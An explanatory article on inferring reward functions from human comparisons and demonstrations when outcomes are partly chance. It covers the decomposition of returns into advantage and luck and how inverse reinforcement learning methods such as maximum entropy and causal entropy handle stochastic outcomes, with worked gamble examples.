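# Learning reward functions from human feedback when a trajectory's return is partly chance

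## Why can one trajectory's return mislead about how good the behaviour was?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements. Usually, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing a machine might do, and trains the machine to collect as much reward as it can. But a good reward function is hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions household robots and cars in city traffic as cases where the right rewards are far from obvious, and game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards as a case where the rewards were badly chosen. Many researchers therefore collect demonstrations, corrections or comparisons from people and fit a reward function to those.

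People often give feedback on a single run, after seeing what the agent did and how it turned out. If the environment is partly random, the result depends on both the agent's decisions and luck, and the run's return alone does not show how much each contributed.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$, with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to end, and a segment is a part of a trajectory.

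The return $G$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many authors use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows a factor of 1, meaning no discounting, when the task has a known length. The formulas below omit discounting.

Chance can enter through the start state, a randomised policy, and the environment's response to an action. The return is then a random variable, as the introductory notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) state explicitly. On the usual view, an agent should maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways a run could go.

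Value functions keep track of that average. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Its value functions carry a star, and they obey

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s')+V^*(s')\right],\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

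The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, compares an action with the best one available. It is zero for a best action and negative for every other.

### A safe option and a gamble

In a simple example, an agent makes one choice and then the run ends. The safe option gives a reward of 0, and the gamble gives +11 or −10 with equal chance. The gamble's mean reward is +0.5, and its standard deviation is 10.5 because each outcome is 10.5 from the mean. In the notation above, $Q^*$ is 0 for the safe option and 0.5 for the gamble, and $V^*$ at the start is 0.5, so the advantage is −0.5 for the safe option and 0 for the gamble.

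So the gamble is the better choice, but it loses half the time. When it loses, the agent that took it ends up 10 points behind the agent that made the worse choice.

A person who compares two recordings sees only one gamble, and averaging over more gambles reduces the effect of chance only slowly. The average of $n$ gambles has a standard deviation of $10.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 441 gambles to bring that down to 0.5, the size of the difference in question. Even then, the average is below zero about 15% of the time.

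### Splitting a return into value, decisions and luck

With the value functions in hand, one can take any return apart exactly. Take a full trajectory from $s_0$ to a terminal state $s_T$, after which there is no more reward, so that $V^*(s_T)=0$. The changes in value from one state to the next add up to the last value minus the first, because everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)\right]=-V^*(s_0).$$

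Adding $V^*(s_0)$ and this sum to the return therefore changes nothing, and

$$G=V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)\right].$$

Now add and subtract $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ inside each bracket. One part of the bracket becomes $Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$, which is the optimal advantage, and the remainder is a luck term $L_t$:

$$G=V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_t,\qquad L_t=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-Q^*(s_t,a_t).$$

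The luck term is the gap between how a step turned out and how it turns out on average. It has mean zero given the state and action, because $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is by definition the average of $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$.

The example has a single step, so the sums have one entry each:

| Run | Return | Value at start | Advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, won | +11 | 0.5 | 0 | +10.5 |
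| Gamble, lost | −10 | 0.5 | 0 | −10.5 |

The agent made the same decision in the winning and losing runs, so the 21-point gap between their returns is entirely luck. It made a mistake only in the safe run, which had the middle return.

The identity holds for every trajectory, whichever policy produced it. Randomness in the agent's own choices, such as tossing a coin to decide between safe and gamble, appears in the advantage rather than in the luck terms. A lucky starting position appears in $V^*(s_0)$. Each luck term has mean zero whatever happened before it, so the variances of these terms add. If the luck at each of a hundred steps has a standard deviation of 1, the total luck in the return has a standard deviation of 10.

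Luck has a mean of zero before the outcome is known, but it averages +10.5 among gambles that won. Keeping only the successful runs as examples of good behaviour therefore selects for luck as well as skill.

*Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill* (Zare, 2000) separates luck from skill in the result of a game of chance. It sets the final score minus the initial expectation equal to net luck plus net skill, with skill measured against perfect play. Zare applied the equation to a match between two backgammon programs, Jellyfish and Snowie. Jellyfish won, for a score of +1, but its estimated luck was +0.865, leaving only 0.135 for skill. Zare concedes that the estimate from one match is still noisy, because the luck figures came from an imperfect program.

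Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, describe a poker hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob a six and a five. The first shared cards include two more sixes, giving Bob three, and Alice loses nine small bets. After examining each decision in the hand, they conclude that Alice outplayed Bob. Their method estimates how each card affected the result, compared with the average effect of the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference. They prove that this correction averages zero even if the values used to compute it are only guesses, as long as the card probabilities are right. Better guesses remove more of the variance. When a program played itself for seventy thousand hands, the correction cut the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand.

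In reinforcement learning, the formula closest to the one above comes from Pan and Schölkopf's *Skill or Luck?* (2024). They begin with two people who buy tickets in a fair lottery, one of whom wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the difference in outcome came from the draw. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of a second player, "nature", and show that a return equals the average return plus the advantages of the agent's actions plus the advantages of nature's. Their version discounts later rewards and measures the average return and the advantages against an arbitrary policy instead of the optimal one, so an action can have a positive advantage. For example, the gamble has an advantage of +0.25 against a policy that picks safe or gamble by coin toss. They also let the reward depend only on the state and action, so luck can enter only through the next state.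 The gamble would fit their version if its payoff came one step later, on leaving a "won" or a "lost" state.

The luck term as written here uses the optimal values and allows chance in the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the same term for the effect of random transitions on expected return.

Ignoring luck can hurt an agent's performance. Pan and Schölkopf trained agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with and without the term for random transitions. They found that the two versions scored about the same in games without random transitions, as expected, but the version with the term did better in games that had them. These agents could observe their rewards, whereas a system that learns from human feedback has to infer the reward function first.

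### Inferring a reward function from feedback

Reward inference estimates a person's reward function from their feedback. It models how probable each piece of feedback would be if a candidate reward function were the person's own. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that makes the observed feedback most probable. Given a prior over reward functions, Bayes' rule instead assigns each candidate a probability.

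All of this needs a formula for the probability of a choice. The common one is logistic. If two options have scores $u_1$ and $u_2$, then

$$P(\text{option 1 over option 2})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta(u_1-u_2)\right)}.$$

This is called the Bradley-Terry model, and the same idea applied to choices among many options is called the Boltzmann or Luce-Shepard rule. $\beta$ measures how reliably the judge picks the higher score. The judge answers at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost never errs when it is large. Some authors use a temperature instead, which is $1/\beta$. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if the judge gets a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%.

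In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the rule to train Atari players and simulated robots. People compared clips one to two seconds long, and each clip's score was the sum of the rewards that a neural network predicted for it. The researchers adjusted the network to make people's answers as probable as possible. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same rule is the standard starting point for reward models that score language-model answers.

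Suppose a judge who knows the odds chooses between safe and gamble a hundred times, and takes the gamble 62 times. With the score of safe fixed at 0 and $\beta$ at 1, the likelihood is highest when the rule gives the gamble a probability of 0.62. This happens when the gamble's score is $\ln(62/38)$, or about 0.49, which is close to the true mean of 0.5. But we can't infer the spread from these choices, because a sure reward of 0.49 would fit them just as well as a gamble between +11 and −10. We also can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards, since only their product enters the formula.

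### Whose noise is it?

The logistic rule is probabilistic, but its noise represents slips, inattention and indifference in the person judging, so it does not account for chance in the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly present the Bradley-Terry model as a description of a noisy or unreliable labeller. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people keep making some errors however large the difference between two clips.

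A judge who never makes mistakes and scores the options by expected reward will choose the gamble over safe in every comparison. If the judge instead scores recorded runs by their returns, the gamble wins when it returned +11 and loses when it returned −10, so it wins half the comparisons. Making this second judge less reliable hardly changes that share, which never rises above about 51% for any value of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, each of this judge's answers is almost certain given the two recordings, but the answers as a whole look like coin tosses.

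### Choices between distributions of outcomes

Feedback comes in many forms besides comparisons, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit most of them into one formula. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, which the person may never have seen listed. A grounding function $\psi$ then assigns to each option a probability distribution over trajectories $\tau$. The person picks an option with probability

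$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c)}[r(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c')}[r(\tau)]\right)},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory under the candidate reward function. With two options this is the logistic rule again, with expected return as the score.

For example, a person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing it stands for the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by the robot staying where it is. A person who presses the button has in effect said that the second trajectory is better. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all the trajectories that keep off the rug, each equally likely. If a person gives several kinds of feedback, and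 each depends only on the reward function, we multiply their probabilities.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the system using their formula has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference. In an environment with chance, the grounding (what each option stands for) matters as much. If "gamble" stands for the lottery, meaning the distribution over both outcomes, its score is 0.5. If it stands for one recorded run, its score is +11 or −10, and taking an expectation over that single trajectory does not remove the luck. Jeon and colleagues list the trajectory itself as the grounding for both comparisons and demonstrations. They briefly mention a variant that scores actions by $Q^*$, which would give the gamble 0.5 however it turned out.

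Knox and colleagues object that scoring segments by the rewards inside them can favour buying a lottery ticket that happened to win. They propose using regret, the negative of the summed optimal advantages, instead. The logistic rule works with any of these scores, so it can't be used to choose between them. The choice depends on what the person knew and was judging, which varies with the kind of feedback. For example, people comparing recordings of the gamble have already seen how the coin landed, which people demonstrating it can't know when they act.

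## What does a demonstration reveal about the reward when outcomes are partly chance?

A demonstrator acts before knowing how chance will affect the outcome, so the choice is evidence about what the person wants. Given that choice, the outcome only adds evidence about the chance process. Some methods of learning from demonstrations infer the reward from the choice alone, while others let the chance outcome affect the inferred reward.

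### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally and look for reward functions that would make the behaviour optimal. A reward function fits a policy $\pi$ if no other action would do better in any state:

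$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))\ge Q^\pi(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Since $Q^\pi$ is an average over what could happen next, this condition is the same whether the demonstrator's gambles won or lost.

Suppose we see someone take a gamble with even odds, and we know that the safe option gives 0 and a loss gives −10, but not the value of a win, $w$. Gambling is optimal only if $0.5w-5\ge 0$, so $w$ is at least 10. It could be 11 or 1,000, and watching the person take the same gamble again would not narrow it down. If we know none of the rewards, a reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, but this is a heuristic, and the person's real reward function may be different.

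Seeing choices in several situations can narrow the range of rewards that would explain them. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud. An observer can conclude that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If the robot later drives through mud to avoid a detour of four steps, the mud penalty is at most that of four steps.

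The same method works with the gamble if its odds change. With a chance $p$ of winning, gambling is worthwhile when $pw\ge 10(1-p)$, so someone who starts gambling once $p$ reaches 10/21, or about 48%, must value the win at 11. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If demonstrators randomise their actions in a particular way, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

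Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the optimal policy (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The ambiguity matters when two reward functions match on everything the demonstrator did but differ on states the demonstrator never reached.

A second difficulty is that an algorithm can't infer a reward from behaviour without assuming how the behaviour depends on the reward, and in people that relationship is very complex (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The methods below make different assumptions about this relationship, so they treat chance differently.

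### Matching what the demonstrator achieves on average

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the ambiguity by aiming only to perform as well as the demonstrator. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. A policy's expected return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is now the list of unknown weights and $\mu(\pi)$ lists the average total of each feature under the policy. If the learner's policy has the same averages as the demonstrator's, its expected return is also the same, whatever the weights are.

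Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats two steps. It finds reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when the margin is small. In a driving simulator, it reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that hit as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover the true reward function.

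Chance enters because the algorithm has to estimate the demonstrator's averages from a limited number of runs. Abbeel and Ng prove that with $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations for the learned policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's expected return, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. They apply it to each feature and add up the chances of failure.

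For the gamble, let the two features be "won" and "lost". The theorem requires the sizes of the weights to add up to at most 1, so we divide the payoffs of +11 and −10 by 21. The gamble has one step, so we can set $\gamma=0$. To get within 0.5 of the demonstrator's expected return in the original units, we need $\epsilon=1/42$. With 95% confidence, the bound is $4\times 42^2\times\ln 80$, or about 31,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer would usually be enough. The bound is so large because the gamble's mean is small compared with its spread.

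With few demonstrations, the observed averages can be impossible to match. Someone who gambles ten times and wins seven has averages of 0.7 for "won" and 0.3 for "lost", but every policy wins and loses equally often in expectation. If we know the odds, we can fix this by using each action's expected outcome instead of its actual result. Both averages for the ten gambles are then 0.5. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention in a footnote that removing the variance due to chance makes better use of limited data.

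### Scoring each action by its expected return

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which applies Bayes' rule to demonstrations. It uses the Boltzmann rule with $Q^*$ as the score, so the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))$.

Suppose that a win is worth 9, 10 or 11, and we initially consider these equally likely. The gamble's mean is then −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and with $\beta$ at 1 the demonstrator gambles 38%, 50% or 62% of the time. After we see one gamble, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the three values to 25%, 33% and 42%. The update is the same whether the gamble won or lost, because the chance of winning doesn't depend on the demonstrator's reward function.

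Ziebart and colleagues object to this rule for a different reason. They describe three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction, a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Both options have the same $Q^*$, so under the rule half of the drivers take route 3 and a quarter take each of the others. They argue that the model should give equally good routes equal probability.

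### Treating outcomes as if the demonstrator chose them

Ziebart and colleagues therefore assign probabilities to whole trajectories. They choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most uncertain one, among those that match the demonstrator's average feature counts. In an environment without chance, this makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return, and each of the three routes gets a probability of one third.

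They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its most likely route matched at least 90% of the real one, by distance, in 53% of test trips, compared with 50% for the rule based on $Q^*$. But they modelled the road network as deterministic, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when outcomes are partly chance.

For random environments, the model's derivation starts by assuming that the outcome of every possible action is already fixed. The demonstrator chooses among the trajectories possible in that fixed world, and the model averages over all such worlds. The gamble has two worlds, one for heads and one for tails. If the win is now worth 9, the gamble's mean is −0.5 and safe is the better choice. The model's demonstrator gambles 99.99% of the time in the heads world and almost never in the tails world. Averaged over both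 worlds, the demonstrator gambles 50% of the time and wins nearly every gamble, which a person could do only by knowing the result of the coin flip in advance.

This average is usually too hard to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues approximate it. They assume that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, and that the number which makes the probabilities add up to one is the same in every world. The result is

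$$P(\tau)\approx\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{G(\tau)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return and $Z$ is the shared number. In the example this assumption fails badly, because the number is about 8,104 in the heads world and 1.00005 in the tails world. The approximation gives:

| Trajectory | Return | Chance, given the action | Weight before dividing by $Z$ | Probability |
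|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.025% |
| Gamble, won | +9 | 0.5 | $0.5e^{9}\approx 4051.5$ | 99.975% |
| Gamble, lost | −10 | 0.5 | $0.5e^{-10}\approx 0.00002$ | less than 0.000001% |

So the rule predicts that people will take this losing bet more than 99.9% of the time. It also predicts that they will almost always win it, which is impossible with a fair coin.

This happens because the rule applies the exponential to each outcome's return before averaging. The gamble's total weight is the average of $e^{G}$, whose logarithm is 8.31, so the rule gives the gamble the same weight as a sure reward of 8.31. Gleave and Toyer describe this as letting the agent get the outcome it wants at a "log cost", which here is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and small next to a prize of 9. In their example, an agent can take a long, certain path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that leads half the time to a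 penalty of 100. If the discount factor is low enough, the rule predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

The same error also distorts the inferred reward. Take a demonstrator who values a win at 9 and gambles 38% of the time, as the $Q^*$ rule predicts. The odds of gambling are then $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61 to 1. To fit these odds with the trajectory rule, we solve

$$0.5e^{w}+0.5e^{-10}=e^{-0.5},$$

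which gives $w\approx\ln 2-0.5\approx 0.19$. The rule can't explain why anyone would refuse a prize of 9, so it concludes that the prize is worth almost nothing. An agent that used this estimate would refuse to gamble until the chance of winning was above 98%, although the demonstrator would break even at 53%.

That calculation uses only how often the person gambled, and takes the value of a loss as known. If we fit the rule to the outcomes too, and let it infer the values of both winning and losing, it sets

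$$r_{\text{won}}-r_{\text{lost}}=\ln\frac{\text{number of wins}}{\text{number of losses}}.$$

The rule infers the demonstrator's preferences from outcomes decided by a coin flip. A demonstrator who wins and loses equally often appears not to care which happens, and the rule values both outcomes at −0.5. One who happens to win three times as often as they lose appears to prefer winning by about 1.1.

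### Causal entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixes the method by restricting what each decision can depend on. An agent doesn't know the next state until it has acted, so future states can't influence earlier actions. The paper replaces the entropy of the whole trajectory with causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen so far.

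Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the causal entropy and the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising this sum therefore favours actions with uncertain results, giving the gamble a bonus of up to $\ln 2$ for its coin toss and the safe action none. Maximising causal entropy alone removes this bonus.

The resulting policy comes from "soft" versions of the value functions:

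$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s')+V^{\text{soft}}(s')\right],\qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)},$$

$$P(a\mid s)=e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}(s)}.$$

The calculation now averages over outcomes before taking the exponential. With a win worth 9, the gamble scores −0.5 and the safe option scores 0. So $V^{\text{soft}}=\ln(1+e^{-0.5})\approx 0.474$, and the probability of gambling is $e^{-0.974}$, or about 38%.

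For a single choice, this gives the same answer as the $Q^*$ rule, but the two can differ when later choices follow. In the example with three routes, the road that splits in two gets an extra $\ln 2$ in its soft value because it has two good continuations. Two thirds of the drivers therefore take it, and each route gets a third. Causal entropy thus keeps the advantage of the 2008 method in deterministic environments, where the two methods are identical, without its bias toward risky choices in random ones.

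Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the new method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering and inferred a cost function from them. A controller optimised for that function did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true costs, whereas an earlier method, maximum margin planning, did poorly. They did not include the 2008 rule, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the causal correction contributed.

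Luck can still affect the learned reward, depending on how the model is fitted. If we maximise the probability of the observed actions directly, the outcomes drop out of the objective. But the standard algorithm adjusts each weight by the difference between the demonstrator's feature counts, which depend on the outcomes, and the counts the model predicts. Gleave and Toyer note that the two methods are equivalent only if the outcome frequencies in the data match the true transition probabilities, which is roughly true in large datasets but not in small ones.

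Suppose that in 100 runs the demonstrator plays safe 62 times, wins 22 gambles and loses 16. The model can match the total of 38 gambles, but it then predicts 19 wins and 19 losses. The demonstrations contain three more wins and three fewer losses than predicted, so every update raises the reward for winning and lowers the reward for losing. The gamble's mean reward stays the same, so the predictions never improve, and the two rewards move further apart for as long as the algorithm runs. Counting expected outcomes instead of actual ones prevents this, as it did for feature matching.

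Many later methods do not model chance. Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL extended the maximum-entropy approach to complex simulated robots by removing the need to know transition probabilities. According to Gleave and Toyer, Guided Cost Learning is well founded only in deterministic environments, and many of the key results for Adversarial IRL hold only in those environments.

### When the demonstrator is wrong about the odds

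Even the causal rule assumes that the demonstrator knows the true probabilities. Suppose a person values the win at 9 but believes it comes up 60% of the time. The gamble is then worth $0.6\times 9-0.4\times 10=1.4$ to them, and they take it about 80% of the time. A learner who assumes the person knows the coin is fair will solve $0.5w-5=1.4$ and conclude the win is worth 12.8. Each percentage point by which the person overestimates the chance of winning adds 0.38 to the learner's estimate.

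In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much such errors affect the inferred reward. One case is the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over random events. They model it by raising each transition probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, chances of 70% and 30% become 84% and 16%. A fair coin's chances would stay at 50%, so the model describes people who are overconfident in the most likely outcome, not people who simply feel lucky.

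Their theoretical results point in two directions. They prove that an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and the real behaviour can cause a very large error in the reward. But the proof uses an artificial demonstrator whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a further assumption, that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, they prove a more useful bound:

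$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $c$ measures how strong the concavity is. The right-hand side measures how far the person's actual policy $\pi^*$ is from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the person visits. The paper also shows that this distance grows at most in proportion to the error in the person's beliefs about transitions.

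They checked this in small grid worlds where a move goes in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The agent can go past lava to a distant goal of unknown value, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. A demonstrator who underestimates the chance of slipping goes for the goal even when the waypoint is the better choice. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the demonstrator's beliefs.

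Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers inferred the pad's position more accurately as they moved their assumed model of the players closer to how people really played.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, which made inference easier. The theory also assumes that the data determine a single reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified. The bound on the effect of wrong beliefs contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, so it may guarantee very little in long tasks.

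A learner could instead try to infer the person's beliefs along with their rewards. In the example, though, a 60% belief with a win worth 9 predicts the same choices as a 50% belief with a win worth 12.8. To tell them apart, the learner needs other evidence, such as the person's choices in other situations or their own estimate of the odds. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and co-authors (2019), who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge of those biases.

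### When the demonstrator's hand slips

A person can also know what to do and fail to do it, for example by pressing the wrong button. Such a slip changes the action, so in the decomposition of the return it lowers the advantage but does not change the luck term.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write the demonstrated action as $a=a^*+\varepsilon$, where $a^*$ is what the person meant to do and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, errors included. Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a radius $\Delta$ of the demonstrated one as one the person might have intended. It then looks for a policy that acts confidently in each state while staying within those limits. If someone teaching a robot to play air hockey sometimes narrowly misses the puck, the simplest policy close to all the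 demonstrations may be one that always hits it.

In tests with simulated errors and with 20 human demonstrators, Sagheb and Losey found that Counter-BC learned better policies than existing methods that use only the demonstrations. Counter-BC doesn't need labels for good and bad demonstrations or a model of the environment.

Counter-BC learns a policy rather than a reward function. It judges each action by its consistency with the others, not by what happened next, so an unlucky bounce of the puck doesn't count against a good shot. However, it can't distinguish a mistake the person makes every time from an intended action. A larger radius gives simpler policies that may drift away from what the person showed, so Sagheb and Losey recommend a small radius for experts and a larger one for beginners. It is also less clear what "nearby" would mean when the actions differ in kind, as in a choice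 between playing safe and gambling.

### Low reward or dislike of risk?

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator cares only about the average return. But many people would refuse a fair coin toss that wins 11 or loses 10, even if they knew the odds and valued the win at exactly 11. A learner that assumes these people maximise expected reward will wrongly infer that they value the win at less than 10.

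A slight dislike of risk is enough to cause this. One way to express it is to ignore some of the best outcomes and average the rest, which finance researchers call conditional value at risk. If a person averages only the worst 95% of cases, the gamble is worth

$$\frac{0.5\times(-10)+0.45\times 11}{0.95}\approx-0.05,$$

and they refuse it.

In *Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning via semi- and non-parametric methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2018) infer both a person's attitude to risk and their cost function. They use a family of risk measures that includes conditional value at risk and ranges from the average cost to the worst case. In a simulated driving game with ten participants, their model captured people's behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible.

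In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replace the usual noisy-rational model with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. In their user studies, the prospect-theory model predicted people's risky choices better than the noisy-rational one, and robots that used it collaborated with people more safely and efficiently. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ideas from distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole distribution of returns and not only its mean.

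A richer model doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If the only evidence is that someone refused the gamble, a low reward, a dislike of risk or a pessimistic belief about the coin would each explain it. For example, three people might refuse for these different reasons. The first values the win at 9. The other two value it at 11, but one averages the worst 95% of cases and the other thinks the chance of winning is only 45%. Observing different choices can distinguish these explanations.

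| Choice offered | Win worth only 9 | Dislikes risk | Pessimistic about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The winning prize for certain, or a sure reward of 10 | Takes the 10 | Takes the prize | Takes the prize |
| The gamble, after learning that the coin is fair | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| A hundred gambles, judged by their total | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

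The choice between two certain rewards isolates the value of the prize, because neither risk nor beliefs about the coin can affect that choice, but it requires a sure reward whose value we already know. Correcting the person's beliefs about the coin identifies the pessimist. The bundle of a hundred gambles identifies the person who dislikes risk, because its mean is +50 and its standard deviation is only 105, so even the worst 95% of cases average about +39.

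The result of the last test depends on the kind of risk aversion. Some people would refuse the bundle too, such as those with an exponential utility function, for whom a hundred independent gambles are exactly a hundred times as bad as one. Smaller stakes would reveal their attitude, because they would accept a toss for +1.1 or −1 if their aversion is mild, but wouldn't help with someone who averages the worst 95% of cases, since dividing both payoffs by ten also divides that average by ten. A learner that doesn't know which kind of person it is watching therefore needs to see choices with different odds, stakes and numbers of gambles, and some that involve no chance.

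## What does a demonstration from a state where the agent erred add?

Watching a person choose in several situations narrows down what they want, but a skilled demonstrator avoids many situations. Suppose an agent must pick up one of two coins and then decide whether to bet. One coin is fair and the other wins only 45% of the time. A loss costs 10 as before, and the learner must infer the value of a win, $w$. A competent person always picks up the fair coin and bets, which shows only that $w$ is at least 10. Now suppose the agent picks up the bad coin by mistake, and the person takes over and plays safe. A bet with that coin is worth $0.45w-5.5$, so $w$ is at most about 12.2. Ordinary demonstrations could not show this upper limit, because the person would never have picked up the bad coin.

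In a counterfactual demonstration, a person shows what the agent should have done from a state in which it erred. The demonstration can be a correction, which improves a run after the fact, or an intervention, in which the person takes over while the agent is still acting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a labeller sees part of a run and can pick a state and name a better action, or make no correction if every action was good. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) starts from a method in which an agent learns from a teacher's approval and disapproval. It lets a disapproving teacher add that another action would have been better in that state, or that the same action would have been good in another state. With a simulated teacher, both additions made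 the agent learn faster, mostly early in training.

An intervention usually comes before the outcome, as an ordinary demonstration does, but a correction comes afterwards, when the person may already know the result. If the agent loses a favourable bet on a coin toss, "You should have played safe" is true of that toss but false of the decision to bet. The formulas below assume that the person is judging the decision, so the formulas fail if people flag runs as errors only because those runs ended badly.

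### Why ordinary demonstrations miss these states

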